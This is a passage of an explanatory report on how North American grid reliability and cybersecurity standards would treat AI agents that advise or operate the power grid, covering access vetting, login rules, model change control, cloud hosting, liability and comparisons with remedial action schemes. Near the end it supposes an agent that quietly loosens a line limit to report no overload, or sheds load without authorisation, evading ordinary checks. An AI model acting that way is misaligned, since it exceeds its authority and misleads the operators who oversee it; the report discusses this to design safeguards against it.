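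A utility can instead install the tool outside the perimeter and send it data. If the link is two-way, the traffic has to pass through a controlled access point. Bender and colleagues suggest using the firewall's rules to find every machine that can connect to a medium-impact system from outside, then checking whether each one is itself a BES Cyber Asset. That search would find an AI server with a two-way link. A link that can only send data outward avoids part of this problem because nobody could use it to send a command back. The operator could still act on the AI's answer, so a one-way link protects the control system from intruders but doesn't show that the advice is harmless.

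The fifteen-minute limit will probably outlast the current standards. In 2026, a NERC team published the first four of about twelve draft standards for both cloud software and on-premises equipment. According to Alrich, the central definition keeps almost all the wording of "BES Cyber Asset" but replaces the device with "one or more cyber services or systems". He supports keeping the time limit but objects that the draft defines neither "service" nor "system", which would leave companies and auditors to argue over what counts. Balloting won't begin before early 2027, and he doubts that the standards will take effect before 2030. If the final standards keep this wording, a language model in the cloud could be subject to the same test as a server in the control room, and a utility would have to decide whether its operators rely on the model's advice in real time.

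## Whether the access rules would treat an AI agent as a person or as software

An AI agent that can operate breakers meets the fifteen-minute test, so a utility would have to work out how the CIP standards apply to it. CIP-004 covers the people who use protected systems, while most of the other cybersecurity standards cover the computers. An agent that logs on to SCADA and sends commands is doing an employee's work, but it is also a program running on a server. The utility might have to vet the agent as it would an employee, or inventory it and record changes to it as it would for a server.

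### What CIP-004 requires

CIP-004 sets the conditions for authorized electronic access, which is permission to log on to a BES Cyber System. The version in force, NERC's *CIP-004-7*, is meant to reduce the risk of compromise "from individuals accessing BES Cyber Systems." Most of it applies to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems with a two-way network connection across the security perimeter. Companies with only low-impact systems are exempt.

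| Requirement | What the company must do for a person | Closest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| R1, awareness | Reinforce good security practice every calendar quarter | Security rules in the agent's instructions |
| R2, training | Train the person on nine topics before granting access, then at least every 15 calendar months | Tests of whether the agent follows security procedures |
| R3, risk assessment | Confirm identity and check seven years of criminal history, then repeat within seven years | Proof of which model is running, and a record of its past failures |
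| R4, access | Authorize access by need, check authorization records every quarter, and review account privileges at least every 15 calendar months | The same steps for the agent's account |
| R5, revocation | Remove remote access within 24 hours of a termination | Disabling the agent's account |
| R6, protected information | Authorize access by need, review it at least every 15 calendar months, and remove it by the end of the day after a termination | Limits on what the agent can read and keep |

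FERC approved the successor, NERC's *CIP-004-8*, in March 2026. It keeps these intervals and still refers to individuals. It extends coverage to hardware that protected virtual machines share with other machines, and to medium-impact systems that people can reach by remote login, even if those systems have no ordinary network connection.

Requirement R4 is the easiest to apply to an agent. The part on authorization covers "electronic access" without mentioning a person, and the 15-month review covers all user accounts. An agent's account would therefore probably need authorization and review whether or not the agent counts as a person. However, the quarterly check covers only individuals, and NERC's sample evidence for the 15-month review compares each account's privileges with the work of the "people assigned to each account." A company could address this by making a named employee responsible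 for the agent's account.

The training requirement suits an AI agent poorly. The nine topics include visitor control, recognizing a security incident and recovering a damaged system. A language model could probably pass a written test on all nine after reading the course material once, but passing would be weak evidence of how it would act during an incident. The model would also lose the material when the session ended unless someone stored it and supplied it again. A written test is weak evidence about employees too, but the company knows them in other ways and they could lose their jobs.

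The criminal history check has to cover the person's current residence and anywhere else they lived for six months or more in the past seven years. If a full check isn't possible, the company must do as much of it as it can and document why it couldn't do the rest. A lawyer might try to apply that provision to an AI agent, which has no residence history, but the company's file would then be complete without containing any information about the agent.

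Identity is harder to confirm for an AI agent than for an employee, who is one person with one history. A utility could run ten copies of the same model at once, each with different instructions and permissions. It would have to record the model version, the account and the running copy separately, because knowing one wouldn't establish the others.

The revocation deadlines suit people who leave or change jobs. A company can disable an agent's account in seconds, and it should, since a faulty agent could take many control actions in 24 hours. It is less clear which event would trigger the deadline for an agent. If a supplier replaces the model behind an agent's account, a different system holds the access, even though nobody has left the company and the account has stayed open.

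### The proposal to vet agents like employees

According to Energy Central, some participants in the discussion that Alrich observed suggested something like a rewrite of CIP-004 that would treat agents as if they had passed the background check and taken the training. The agents could then receive full electronic access to BES Cyber Systems. Alrich doesn't report the participants' reasons, but a good case for the idea might go as follows:

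1. If utilities let agents act, each agent will need some way to log on.
2. An agent with its own account leaves a record of its actions, whereas one that borrows an employee's account makes it hard to tell who did what.
3. CIP-004 already provides for access by need, regular reviews and prompt revocation, and both companies and auditors know how to use it.
4. Bringing agents under CIP-004 would therefore be safer than leaving each utility to invent its own arrangement.

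Suppose a utility gave an AI agent an account that could shift up to 200 megawatts between power plants but couldn't open breakers. An engineer would own the account, review its privileges and be able to shut it down. This would be better than giving the agent an administrator's password and no owner.

The argument is convincing about accounts, but it gives no reason to pretend the agent has passed a background check. It also supports narrow access, not the full access in Alrich's account of the proposal. A utility could have everything in the 200-megawatt example without treating the agent as a person.

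Alrich would go further and bar agents from controlling any system that operates or monitors the bulk electric system, as well as from employee-style access. He thinks people accept a risky technology when they can assess the risk beforehand and when the supplier can fix serious faults or at least warn about them. He thinks language models meet neither condition.

CIP-004 only reduces the risk from people, since no background check can guarantee that an employee will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line. Alrich wants that guarantee for an AI agent, which is too much to require in an argument about access rules.

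A narrower and stronger objection is that an AI agent can't meaningfully pass a criminal history check. The check is useful because people's past conduct helps predict their future conduct, and because they remain legally responsible for what they do. A model released last month has no comparable history, and nobody can prosecute it. Declaring it vetted would imply evidence that doesn't exist. The agent might still be more reliable than the average operator, but performance tests would have to show that.

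### The agent as part of a protected system

If an agent is software, CIP-004 does not need to change. The utility would classify the server that runs the agent as a BES Cyber Asset, include it in a BES Cyber System and protect it accordingly. Automatic generation control is software that already sends commands to power plants every few seconds, and the criminal history checks in CIP-004 don't apply to it. Treating agents as software is a problem for Alrich's argument, because leaving CIP-004 as it is would not by itself keep them away from the controls.

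The utility couldn't avoid these protections by putting the agent's server somewhere else. Lew Folkerth, a consultant at ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional entities, argues in *Remote Access* (2019) that a remote device is itself a BES Cyber Asset if it can affect the grid within fifteen minutes. In his example, a transmission operator connects a laptop to a control-room console from outside. The laptop can then do whatever the console can, so it needs the same class of protection. Folkerth's column isn't binding, but it draws on a 2013 FERC order that gives a similar example.

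In that example, the operator needs vetting and the laptop needs technical protection. An agent runs on a computer without an operator, so the vetting would apply to the people who can log on to that computer. These would include the computer's administrators, the engineers who edit the agent's standing instructions and any supplier staff who can change the model while it runs.

Treating the agent as software fits the current wording better than treating it as a person. It also directs the background checks at people who could tamper with the agent. But the standards for computers were written for software that changes when someone installs something, and AI agents fit that description poorly.

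NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the version of the account control standard now in force, requires companies to authenticate interactive users, inventory generic accounts and identify the individuals who may use shared ones. An agent should have its own account, with only the privileges its task needs. If several agents shared an account, the log could record that the account opened a breaker but not which agent did it.

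### Whether a person is connecting

CIP-005 controls traffic into the protected network, and its strictest login rules apply to interactive remote access. NERC currently defines this as "user-initiated access by a person" using remote access technology, and excludes communication between systems. The revised definition still refers to access by a person and still excludes communication between systems.

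The difference matters because interactive access is subject to specific controls, which Ferris (2025) lists in *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* for the version in force. The person must go through an intermediate system, a separate server that admits only authorized users. The connection must be encrypted as far as that server, and the person must log in with multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code from a token.

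An agent that connects by itself isn't a person, so the definition doesn't seem to cover it. But the drafters' reason for excluding software applies less well to an agent than to older software. In 2022 NERC gave the example of a batch process, a job that a computer runs unattended, which can't read a code from a token and type it in. An AI agent with access to the device or mailbox that receives the code might do this easily. The practical reason for the exclusion would then no longer apply, though the wording would still exclude the agent.

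Treating the agent as software could therefore leave it with weaker login checks than the employee whose work it takes over. Ten years ago FERC warned of a similar gap. Where the rules for interactive access didn't apply, it said, a machine might reach a BES Cyber System without credentials and over an unencrypted channel (quoted in Alrich, 2016). The standards now require companies to be able to detect and disable a vendor's remote sessions, and slides in Texas RE's *CIP-005-7* (2022) apply that rule to both people and systems.

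Those vendor rules wouldn't help if the utility ran the agent itself, but some general protections would remain. NERC's *CIP-005-8*, the approved successor, requires companies to allow only the network traffic they need, document the reason for it and block everything else. They must also be able to detect malicious traffic at control centers with high- or medium-impact systems. These requirements don't verify that a command came from the right agent, so a sensible utility would add strong authentication even where the definition of interactive access didn't require it.

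Auditors may also struggle to tell the two kinds of access apart. Engineers and automated programs both use Secure Shell, a common way of sending typed commands to another computer. ReliabilityFirst warns that the protocol does not show a firewall or an auditor whether a person is typing. If a connection bypasses the intermediate system, the company has to show that nobody could use it interactively. That would be difficult to show for an agent that types a command, reads the reply and chooses the next command, as a person would. Sending the agent through the intermediate system and recording its sessions would be easier to defend.

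A utility could avoid much of this problem by placing the agent's server inside one of its security perimeters, because connections that start there don't count as interactive remote access, even when a person makes them. Folkerth's reading would require this placement anyway for an agent that can act within fifteen minutes. Security would then depend on the protections around the server and the limits on the agent's account.

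### An agent using an employee's login

The rules fit worst when an agent works through a person's account. Suppose a dispatcher at home passes the multi-factor login, opens a session on a control-room console and lets an AI assistant on the laptop take over the mouse and keyboard. A person started the session, so the interactive access rules apply, and the utility can show that it followed all of them. The dispatcher has had the training and background check, and the quarterly review finds a valid authorization record.

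The log attributes the control actions to the dispatcher, although the agent chooses them. If the agent opens the wrong breaker, investigators may not be able to tell whether the dispatcher chose the action, approved it or had no part in it. The laptop would also be a BES Cyber Asset on Folkerth's reading, and the company would have to account for the agent as software on it.

CIP-004 doesn't clearly prohibit an authorized person from handing a live session to a program, because there was no reason to consider that possibility when the standard was written. A utility could prohibit it in its own policy and block unapproved software on any device that can reach the controls. It should probably do both before it considers giving an agent an official account.

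### When the model or its instructions change

CIP-010 requires companies to know what is installed on a protected system and to control changes to it. Slides in Texas RE's *Vulnerability and Configuration Management* list what the baseline, the official record of a system's configuration, must include under the version in force:

- the operating system and its version, or the firmware if there is no operating system
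- commercial and open-source applications, with their versions
- custom software
- network ports that other computers can reach
- installed security patches

The company must authorize and document any change that departs from this baseline. Before making the change, it must work out which of the security controls in CIP-005 and CIP-007 could be affected.

A language model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The list doesn't mention weights, but a utility could reasonably record a model as an application with a version number. If the supplier changed the weights without changing the name, the utility could end up using a different model through the same connection, without having authorized or recorded the change. To comply in any meaningful way, the utility would need a fixed version that only it could replace.

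Fixing the model's version in place solves only part of the problem, because the required review is about security. A new model could leave every port and password unchanged but shed load where the old one would have shifted production between plants. The company could correctly authorize the update under CIP-010 without noticing this difference.

The approved successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, may be looser on this point. It requires companies to authorize changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls." This wording suits virtual machines, which companies may create, move and delete all day. But the way an agent chooses between two power plants isn't a cybersecurity control, so on a narrow reading, a company could replace the model without authorization under this provision if the new one didn't affect the security controls. A cautious company would still record the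 exact model version.

An agent's behavior also changes with its prompt, the text it receives as instructions and information. Adding "avoid load shedding unless no other remedy exists" could change its choice during an overload without any change to the software. The standing part of the prompt resembles a configuration file, and a utility could store it, restrict who edits it and test each new version. The utility couldn't do this for the rest of the prompt, such as live measurements, alarms and operators' questions, which must change from minute to minute for the agent to be useful. An attacker may be able to change these inputs too.

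CIP-013 requires a company to plan how it will handle risks from suppliers when it buys products and services for high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must cover, among other topics, security incidents at the supplier, known vulnerabilities, remote access and proof that software is genuine. FERC ordered a supply chain standard in 2016, and NERC later submitted the first version of CIP-013 together with revisions to CIP-005 and CIP-010.

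A change in a model's judgment isn't obviously any of these. The utility would have to ask for more in its contract, such as advance notice of any change to the model and a period in which the old version stays available. It would also have to check that the supplier met these terms. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes a company that hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date. The contractor didn't do the work, the company failed to oversee it, and unnecessary connections stayed open.

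### What the March 2026 order changed

FERC's order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) makes it easier to run an agent on a utility's own modern hardware. The 11 standards it approved recognize virtual machines and allow security models that check each connection separately instead of relying on one border around a network. Companies can adopt them early at six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect in May, and the first of those dates passed in late November 2026.

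The order did not settle whether the rules treat an AI agent as a person or as software. The four new defined terms (Cyber System, Management Interface, Shared Cyber Infrastructure and Virtual Cyber Asset) all describe computing equipment or ways to administer it. They fit with treating an agent as software, but none addresses software that makes an operator's decisions.

Companies that want to use AI may be tempted by another change, which makes several requirements apply "per system capability". A company can now use another safeguard if it can show that a system is incapable of the required one. NERC's example was a "black box" device with few settings, and Alrich uses the same phrase for language models. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves exceptions with little oversight, so it told NERC to write clear criteria for exceptions, require companies to report them, and send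 FERC an annual summary.

The training, background check and access rules in CIP-004-8 don't contain the phrase, so it wouldn't make the proposal to vet agents workable. A utility couldn't claim an exception on the ground that an agent is incapable of having a criminal record.

### Models in the cloud

Many of the most capable models are available only through a supplier's cloud service. The CIP standards don't prohibit or mention the cloud, but FERC's audit staff wrote in October 2025 that companies have no clear way to show compliance when they use it.

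The staff's concerns match the requirements already described. Under CIP-004, the utility would need evidence of identity and background checks for the cloud provider's employees, whom it doesn't manage. Under CIP-010, it would need a baseline for machines whose configuration the provider keeps private, and it would have to verify the source and integrity of new software. The utility must also assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, and a provider is unlikely to let a customer actively probe its systems.

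The audits found two companies in this position. One used a cloud service to run the system that controls entry to its secured areas. The other used a cloud service for multi-factor authentication, including for remote access to devices inside its security perimeter. Neither had a written agreement with its provider on roles, security controls and compliance, and neither could show that it complied with CIP-004-7 and CIP-010-4.

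Both cases involved supporting systems, not software that operated the grid, and neither company had taken the obvious step of getting a written agreement. The cases therefore don't prove that a better prepared company would fail. But FERC's staff also thought it unlikely that companies could currently produce the necessary evidence, and advised those with high- or medium-impact systems to check that no part of a BES Cyber System was in the cloud.

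Alrich takes a firmer position in Energy Central's *NERC auditors are already identifying potential CIP/cloud violations*. He estimates that about 110 requirements and parts of requirements apply to a BES Cyber System in the cloud. Some require device-level records that cloud customers can't keep. He also doubts that a large provider would negotiate special terms for a small group of utilities.

It probably wouldn't help for the utility to keep the program that sends commands on its own premises and run only the model in the cloud, because the fifteen-minute test would still apply to the model, as it does with one-click redispatch. A local program that checked each command could reduce the danger, but the utility would still have to show what that program could catch.

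The rules are less restrictive for low-impact systems. Alrich reports in Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* that a handful of low-impact control centers already run in the cloud, and he sees no compliance problem because the utility can produce the necessary evidence itself. But a control center that operates power plants becomes medium impact when the plants it controls in one interconnection reach 1,500 megawatts, and small generators on distribution lines count toward the total. If a company used a cloud-hosted agent to run 1,400 megawatts of wind and solar power in one interconnection and then bought another 150 megawatts there, its control center would become medium impact, and the company might no longer be able to show that the same agent complied.

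Keeping services out of the cloud also has drawbacks. Alrich describes an auditor who, around 2017, had to make a large utility give up a cloud-based security monitoring service, even though the auditor believed the utility's control centers would be less well protected without it. A utility could face a similar choice between a stronger model in the cloud and a weaker one it can run itself.

The virtualization order did not remove this obstacle. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud deployment, but FERC declined because the subject was outside the scope of the proceeding. Until NERC's new standards for cloud software take effect, a utility could most easily defend letting an agent act on a high- or medium-impact system if it held the model's weights and ran them on its own protected servers. The utility could then freeze the model version, vet everyone with access to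 the servers and give auditors a baseline, but it would also have to maintain and secure the model without relying on the supplier's cloud.

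## Who may operate the grid, and what existing automation shows

A utility that meets every CIP requirement must still meet the operating standards, which cover how companies run the grid and who does the work. Supporters of AI control can argue that no reliability standard requires a human to take each control action. The wording of the standards supports this argument better when a company acts on its own equipment than when it issues a command to another company. The standards still require certified people in the control room.

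### What the standards require of operators

The best support for the claim is in TOP-001, which requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions" and places the same duty on balancing authorities. IRO-001 has a similar requirement for reliability coordinators. These are all organizations, and neither standard specifies whether a person or a machine must carry out their own actions. A balancing authority already meets part of its duty through automatic generation control, which acts without an operator's decision.

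PER-003 requires these organizations to staff their real-time operating positions with system operators who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and maintain through continuing education. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as "an individual at a Control Center" who operates the BES or directs its operation in real time. Under the present definition, an AI agent can't be a system operator because it isn't an individual, so a utility could not replace the operator on duty with an AI agent. *Control Room of the Future*, a set of slides by Choi from a US national laboratory, lists the question "Does AI follow NERC certification?" among the hurdles to using AI in grid operation.

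The utility might still give the agent much of that operator's work. PER-003 more plausibly requires a certified operator to be present and in charge than to perform every reliability task of the position personally. The stricter reading would also prohibit automatic generation control, which does a large part of a balancing authority's job and which nobody treats as a violation.

Under a footnote to PER-003, people without a certificate, such as trainees, may perform reliability tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility for the work. The footnote applies to "personnel", so it doesn't strictly cover software. If NERC applied the same idea to AI agents, they could act only under human supervision.

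NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (2014), the text of PER-005-2 as filed with FERC, calls for systematic training of people who perform or support real-time operations. Each company lists the real-time reliability tasks its operators perform and trains them for those tasks. If an agent took over the choice of which plants to adjust during an overload, the company might remove that task from the list. Its operators would then get less practice at a task they would have to do whenever the agent failed.

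### Commands to other companies

The glossary defines an Operating Instruction as "a command by operating personnel" who are responsible for real-time operation. The command must be to change or preserve the state of some part of the BES, and discussing possible remedies doesn't count. When an agent opens a breaker at its own utility, that is one of the utility's "own actions" and needs no Operating Instruction. But if the agent tells another company to lower a plant's output, the message doesn't seem to be an Operating Instruction, because an agent isn't operating personnel.

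That probably means the other company has no duty under TOP-001 to obey the message, though it doesn't make the message illegal. In an emergency, a plant's staff might reasonably wait for a call from a person, losing the minutes the agent had saved.

COM-002 is also written for people talking to each other. Companies must have written protocols for the staff who give and receive Operating Instructions. When an instruction is spoken and "person-to-person", the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms it was repeated correctly or gives it again. This catches simple errors, such as a wrong breaker number. If a voice agent phoned a power plant, the call wouldn't be "person-to-person", so the requirement to repeat the instruction would not clearly apply.

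However, PJM's dispatch program and automatic generation control both send signals to plants that other companies own, and the plants follow them because of market rules and agreements. A utility could therefore arrange in advance for other companies to accept certain commands from its agent. In the hypothetical overload case, the owner of plant B might agree to follow any request to raise the plant's output by up to 200 megawatts. The agent could draft any instruction outside the agreement for a system operator to issue.

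### NERC's position on final input

In a November 2024 white paper, NERC wrote that the operator "should have the final input". This could mean that an operator must approve every control action, or only that an operator must be able to override the AI. The second meaning fits better with the rest of the paper, because its category of active control includes systems that don't wait for approval.

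In either case the position isn't enforceable, because a white paper hasn't gone through the approval process for a standard. An auditor who found an agent acting alone would have to identify a requirement that the company had broken.

The paper may still influence what companies do. A drafting team could start from it, and so could a state commission reviewing, after an outage, whether the utility had acted prudently. A utility that had read NERC's advice and ignored it would have to explain why.

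### Who answers for a wrong action

If an agent breaks a reliability standard, the responsible entity is in violation. The utility can't excuse the violation by showing that the software chose the action, just as it can't blame a contractor. However, a wrong action isn't always a violation. An agent might needlessly disconnect a line without exceeding any limit, which might anger customers without leading to a NERC penalty.

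FERC's January 2025 inflation adjustment set the maximum penalty at $1,584,648 per violation per day. Actual penalties are usually far lower, but Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* reports that penalties for violating non-CIP standards are rising, both per violation and in total.

Penalties for an agent's mistakes are probably too small to ensure that a company uses only a good one. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 blackout cited estimates that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Even a large penalty would cover a tiny part of such a loss, and most of the people who bear it have no say in whether a utility uses an agent.

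It is less settled how the utility and its supplier would share the cost. Section 215 gives FERC jurisdiction over the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, and a company that only sells a model is normally none of these. The utility would therefore have to recover its losses through the contract, and software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over some period. Suppose a utility pays $500,000 a year for an agent, the contract caps liability at one year's fees, and the agent causes a violation that lasts three days. The maximum penalty would be 3 × $1,584,648, or about $4.75 million. The supplier would owe at most $500,000 of that, and only if the utility could show that the fault lay in the model rather than in the utility's own instructions, data or settings.

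If the supplier ran the agent itself, NERC might require it to register as a generator operator. Companies that operate power plants for other owners already register this way, and a supplier whose agent decided the output of several customers' wind farms would be doing similar work. Once registered, the supplier would be directly responsible for any violations of the standards that apply to generator operators.

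A certified operator could also be held responsible for an agent's decisions that nobody had a chance to prevent. NERC penalizes organizations, but an employer can discipline an operator who was supposed to be supervising the agent, even if the agent acted faster than anyone could follow.

### The argument from existing automation

Supporters of AI control have a precedent in the machines that already act on the grid without a human decision. Their argument has three premises:

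1. The reliability standards already allow automatic devices to take control actions, including disconnecting customers.
2. The standards accept these devices because engineers have studied and tested them, even though no person approves each action.
3. An AI agent could go through a comparable review.

If all three premises are true, a rule that a human must approve every action would hold AI to a stricter standard than other automation. The first premise is true. Relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls too low take one of the most serious actions available on a grid, and they do it without an operator's approval because no operator could decide in time. Planners set beforehand how much load to disconnect at each frequency, with disconnection typically starting between 59 and 59.5 cycles a second.

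Utilities have automated some grid work because it is constant and routine, rather than because it requires speed. Automatic generation control, for example, works over seconds and minutes, and an operator could in principle phone each plant instead. Some of the work that agents might do is also constant and routine, which is a reason to automate it.

Remedial action schemes are the closest precedent because they respond to trouble on the wider network. They detect "predetermined System conditions" and automatically take corrective action, according to the definition quoted in FERC's 2017 order on the standard for these schemes. This action may include changing or cutting off generation, disconnecting load or reconfiguring the network. In a typical case, two lines connect a group of power plants to a city, and neither can carry the plants' full output alone. When one line trips, the scheme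 immediately reduces generation to protect the other.

Whether an AI agent fits this definition may depend on its instructions. Suppose a utility told its agent to watch the invented 1,000-megawatt line and shift generation whenever it overloaded. The condition is predetermined and the response is automatic, so the agent looks like a remedial action scheme, even though it calculates the size of the shift itself. If the utility instead told the agent to keep the whole area secure, nobody would have determined the conditions in advance, and the agent might fall outside the definition. In that case, the narrow agent would need independent approval, but the much more powerful one would not.

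The glossary also excludes several kinds of automation, including automatic generation control and sequences that run only when a system operator starts them. The second exclusion would probably cover the one-click redispatch tool. These exclusions make sense for equipment whose behavior engineers know well, but they could exempt an AI agent from review because of how a company categorized it.

### How a remedial action scheme gets approved

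The third premise depends on what a comparable review would involve. The standard is PRC-012-2, which FERC approved in September 2017. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out a process that continues for as long as the scheme exists:

1. The owner sends the reliability coordinator a description of the scheme before putting it into service. The file includes the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes, its settings and detection logic, and studies of what happens if it acts by mistake or fails to act.
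2. The reliability coordinator reviews the file within four full calendar months, unless the two agree on another schedule. It checks, among other things, that the logic matches the right actions to the right conditions and that the scheme won't interfere with other automatic equipment.
3. The owner resolves every reliability problem the review finds. Only then can it get approval and put the scheme into service.
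4. Within 120 days of each time the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, the owner takes part in an analysis of whether it was correctly triggered, responded as designed, solved the problem and had any harmful side effects.
5. At least every five years, a planning coordinator studies whether the scheme still works on a grid that may have changed around it.
6. At least every six years, the owner takes part in a functional test of the scheme.
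7. If any of these checks finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a corrective plan, which it must then carry out.

The reliability coordinator does the review because it sees the widest area and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. It can bring in other experts, but it remains responsible for the review.

Most schemes must also pass two tests based on the failure of a single component. If a faulty component makes the scheme act when it shouldn't, the grid must remain stable without cascading outages, equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltages must stay within limits. If a component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standards require. Limited-impact schemes, which can't cause or contribute to cascading or instability, have lighter tests and need a functional test only every twelve years. NERC gives the example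 of a scheme that disconnects load or generation to relieve one overloaded line, provided studies show that neither a mistaken operation nor a failure would do wider harm.

An AI agent could go through some of this review. A reviewer could treat the model as a single component and assume that it sends the worst command its account allows. In the invented case, the agent can shift at most 200 megawatts between plants A and B. If it shifted all 200 in the wrong direction, the overloaded line would reach 1,240 megawatts, as it did when the advisory AI confused the two plants. The agent would fail the test if that loading exceeded every applicable rating. But the utility could add a simple program to block any shift that would increase the loading on an overloaded line. The reviewer could check that program without understanding the model, then study how the shifts it still allowed would affect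 other lines. The worst case would be much harder to study if the agent could open any breaker in the region.

Keeping the approval up to date would be another problem. Any functional modification needs a new review, including any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors. NERC doesn't count a change in trigger level alone as a functional modification, so an owner could make a scheme ready to act at 450 megawatts instead of 500 without a new review. Replacing an agent's language model looks much more like changing the logic than changing a trigger level. If a utility replaced the model every six months, a full review could take up four months of each cycle.

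The analysis after each operation would also be a burden, because remedial action schemes seldom act and an agent might act often. If an agent acted five times a day and each analysis took the full 120 days, the utility would have 600 analyses open at once. It would probably have to group similar actions and examine only the unusual ones. Investigators would also have difficulty deciding whether the agent "responded as designed", since no engineer had designed the particular response. They could ask whether the action was reasonable, but that is a standard employers use to judge people.

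### Whether existing devices are different because they are deterministic

Alrich accepts relays and programmable controllers because they act "deterministically", as he wrote in Energy Central. He doesn't reject everything called AI, either. His 2026 article there contrasts language models with expert systems, which developers build by interviewing experts and turning their answers into if-then rules. A person can read those rules and judge whether the system is safe to deploy.

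Alrich's objection is really about predictability, on which relays and language models differ greatly. "Deterministic" isn't quite the right word for this difference, because a deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, and a neural network does that too if nobody changes its weights. A utility could set up a language model to give the same answer each time it received exactly the same text, but it still couldn't work out beforehand what the model would do with text that nobody had tried.

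Predictable automatic devices can still cause great harm. During the 2003 blackout, high current and low voltage on the heavily loaded Sammis-Star line in Ohio matched a relay's settings for a short circuit, so the relay tripped the line even though there was no short circuit. The task force identified this as the start of the uncontrolled cascade. On September 8, 2011, an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant separated San Diego from the grid to its north during a disturbance that left about 2.7 million customers without power. FERC and NERC found that none of the affected companies, including the scheme's owner, had studied how the scheme would affect the wider grid when it operated.

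These cases partly support Alrich. After 2003, engineers could identify the settings that made relays treat heavy load as a fault, and NERC wrote a standard to prevent the same mistake in other relays. A supplier might not be able to correct a language model so precisely. But the San Onofre scheme was predictable and still helped black out a city, because nobody had studied its effect on the grid. Review therefore has to cover both how a device works and how it affects the grid.

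### Adaptive and learned controllers

Adaptive relays fall between fixed relays and AI agents. An adaptive relay may switch between groups of settings as the grid changes, for example when a nearby power plant shuts down. Engineers prepare each group in advance, so they can test them all.

Software that calculates new settings while it runs is a harder case. Suppose an AI set the trigger level of a remedial action scheme every hour. Under PRC-012-2, adding the AI would probably count as a change in logic and need approval, but the hourly changes might not. The reviewer would have to approve a range of trigger levels and study the scheme at both ends of the range, and perhaps at points in between.

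Machine learning also has narrow roles in protection equipment. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection and Control* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023) lists two existing applications. One is a neural network that detects a secondary arc, a small electric arc that can persist after a relay disconnects one of a line's three phases, because the other two are still live. If the breaker closes again before the arc has gone out, the fault returns. The network only has to detect the arc, and engineers can test it on recorded and simulated arcs.

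The other example uses AI to find good settings for distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is. A search program generates many combinations of settings and keeps improving the better ones. Hu and colleagues include a real case comparing the results with conventional settings on a 115-kilovolt line. This method can be used without giving AI any control over the grid, since engineers can check the settings before loading them into an ordinary relay. They class wide-area control by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, as still emerging. Their criteria for accepting AI in the field include introducing it gradually, testing the main risk scenarios and having a backup in case it fails.

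The best-known trial of a learned controller in a transmission control center took place in Jiangsu, China. In 2020, Ruisheng Diao, Di Shi and colleagues described using reinforcement learning to train software that keeps voltages within limits and reduces transmission losses without overloading any line. They installed a prototype in the provincial power company's control center, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. Once trained, the software could choose an action in less than a second.

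The trial shows that a learned controller can work with live data from a real grid. It is weaker evidence that one can safely run a grid alone, because the researchers tested the controller's actions by calculating their effects on snapshots of the grid's actual condition. Such calculations can show that a voltage would have returned to within its limits, but not how well the controller would cope with a stuck switch or a delayed command. The controller's task was also much narrower than an agent's, since it read a fixed set of measurements and chose from a fixed set of adjustments. The researchers retrained it periodically, so any version a regulator approved would soon have been replaced.

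Language-model agents have less of a record on real grids. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that the few prototype energy agents that carry out a whole cycle of work themselves, from accepting a goal to executing a plan and learning from the result, act only on simulators. Tools that advise operators, or that make one kind of adjustment, have gone beyond simulators.

### Authorizing actions and authorizing goals

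Zhang and colleagues also identify a weakness in the argument from existing automation. They argue that energy companies authorize particular actions, such as an order, a switching step or a setting, whereas an agent receives a goal and works out the actions itself. A reinforcement-learning controller with frozen weights still resembles equipment, because engineers can fix the version, list its available actions and test it before use. But an agent's actions on a given day also depend on what it has read, what it remembers, which tools it has and which other agents it has given work to.

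The difference matters most when a problem has no acceptable solution. Suppose the agent in the invented overload case must bring the line from 1,120 megawatts down to 1,000 by shifting generation, but plant B can raise its output by only 150 megawatts. That shift takes 150 × 0.6 = 90 megawatts off the line and leaves it at 1,030. A conventional optimization program with a fixed limit would report that it found no solution. An agent might instead use the 1,120-megawatt emergency rating as its limit and report no overload, or it might disconnect customers to remove the last 30 megawatts. Either could be the right choice, but the utility never authorized the agent to make it.

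Zhang and colleagues warn that ordinary checks may miss an agent's change to a limit. If a safety program checks the agent's plan against the new limit, the plan will pass. A utility could prevent this by keeping the limits in a separate program that the agent can't change. The agent could still choose badly among actions that respect every limit. It could also produce a plan that ends safely but overloads a line halfway through, so the safety program would have to check each step as well as the result.

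Their description of current practice fits automatic equipment better than it fits North American operators. For automatic equipment, PRC-012-2 does authorize a fixed set of conditions and responses. But TOP-001 gives a transmission operator a broad duty to keep its area reliable, and the company passes much of that duty to the certified operator on shift, who may choose a remedy that nobody wrote down. The standards therefore already allow someone to pursue a goal on the grid, but they were written with a trained person in mind. An AI agent would need the authority an operator has, and it would also have to pass the kind of review that applies to automatic equipment.

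To close this gap, Zhang and colleagues propose authorizing a goal and limits on how the agent may pursue it. The utility would specify which problems the agent may take on, which constraints it may relax, the range the grid must stay within at every step, and how much the agent may promise to other parties. For the overloaded line, the authorization might allow the agent to shift up to 200 megawatts between two named plants, forbid load shedding, and require the agent to call the operator if the line would still exceed 1,000 megawatts. A reliability coordinator could review those terms much as it reviews a remedial action scheme.

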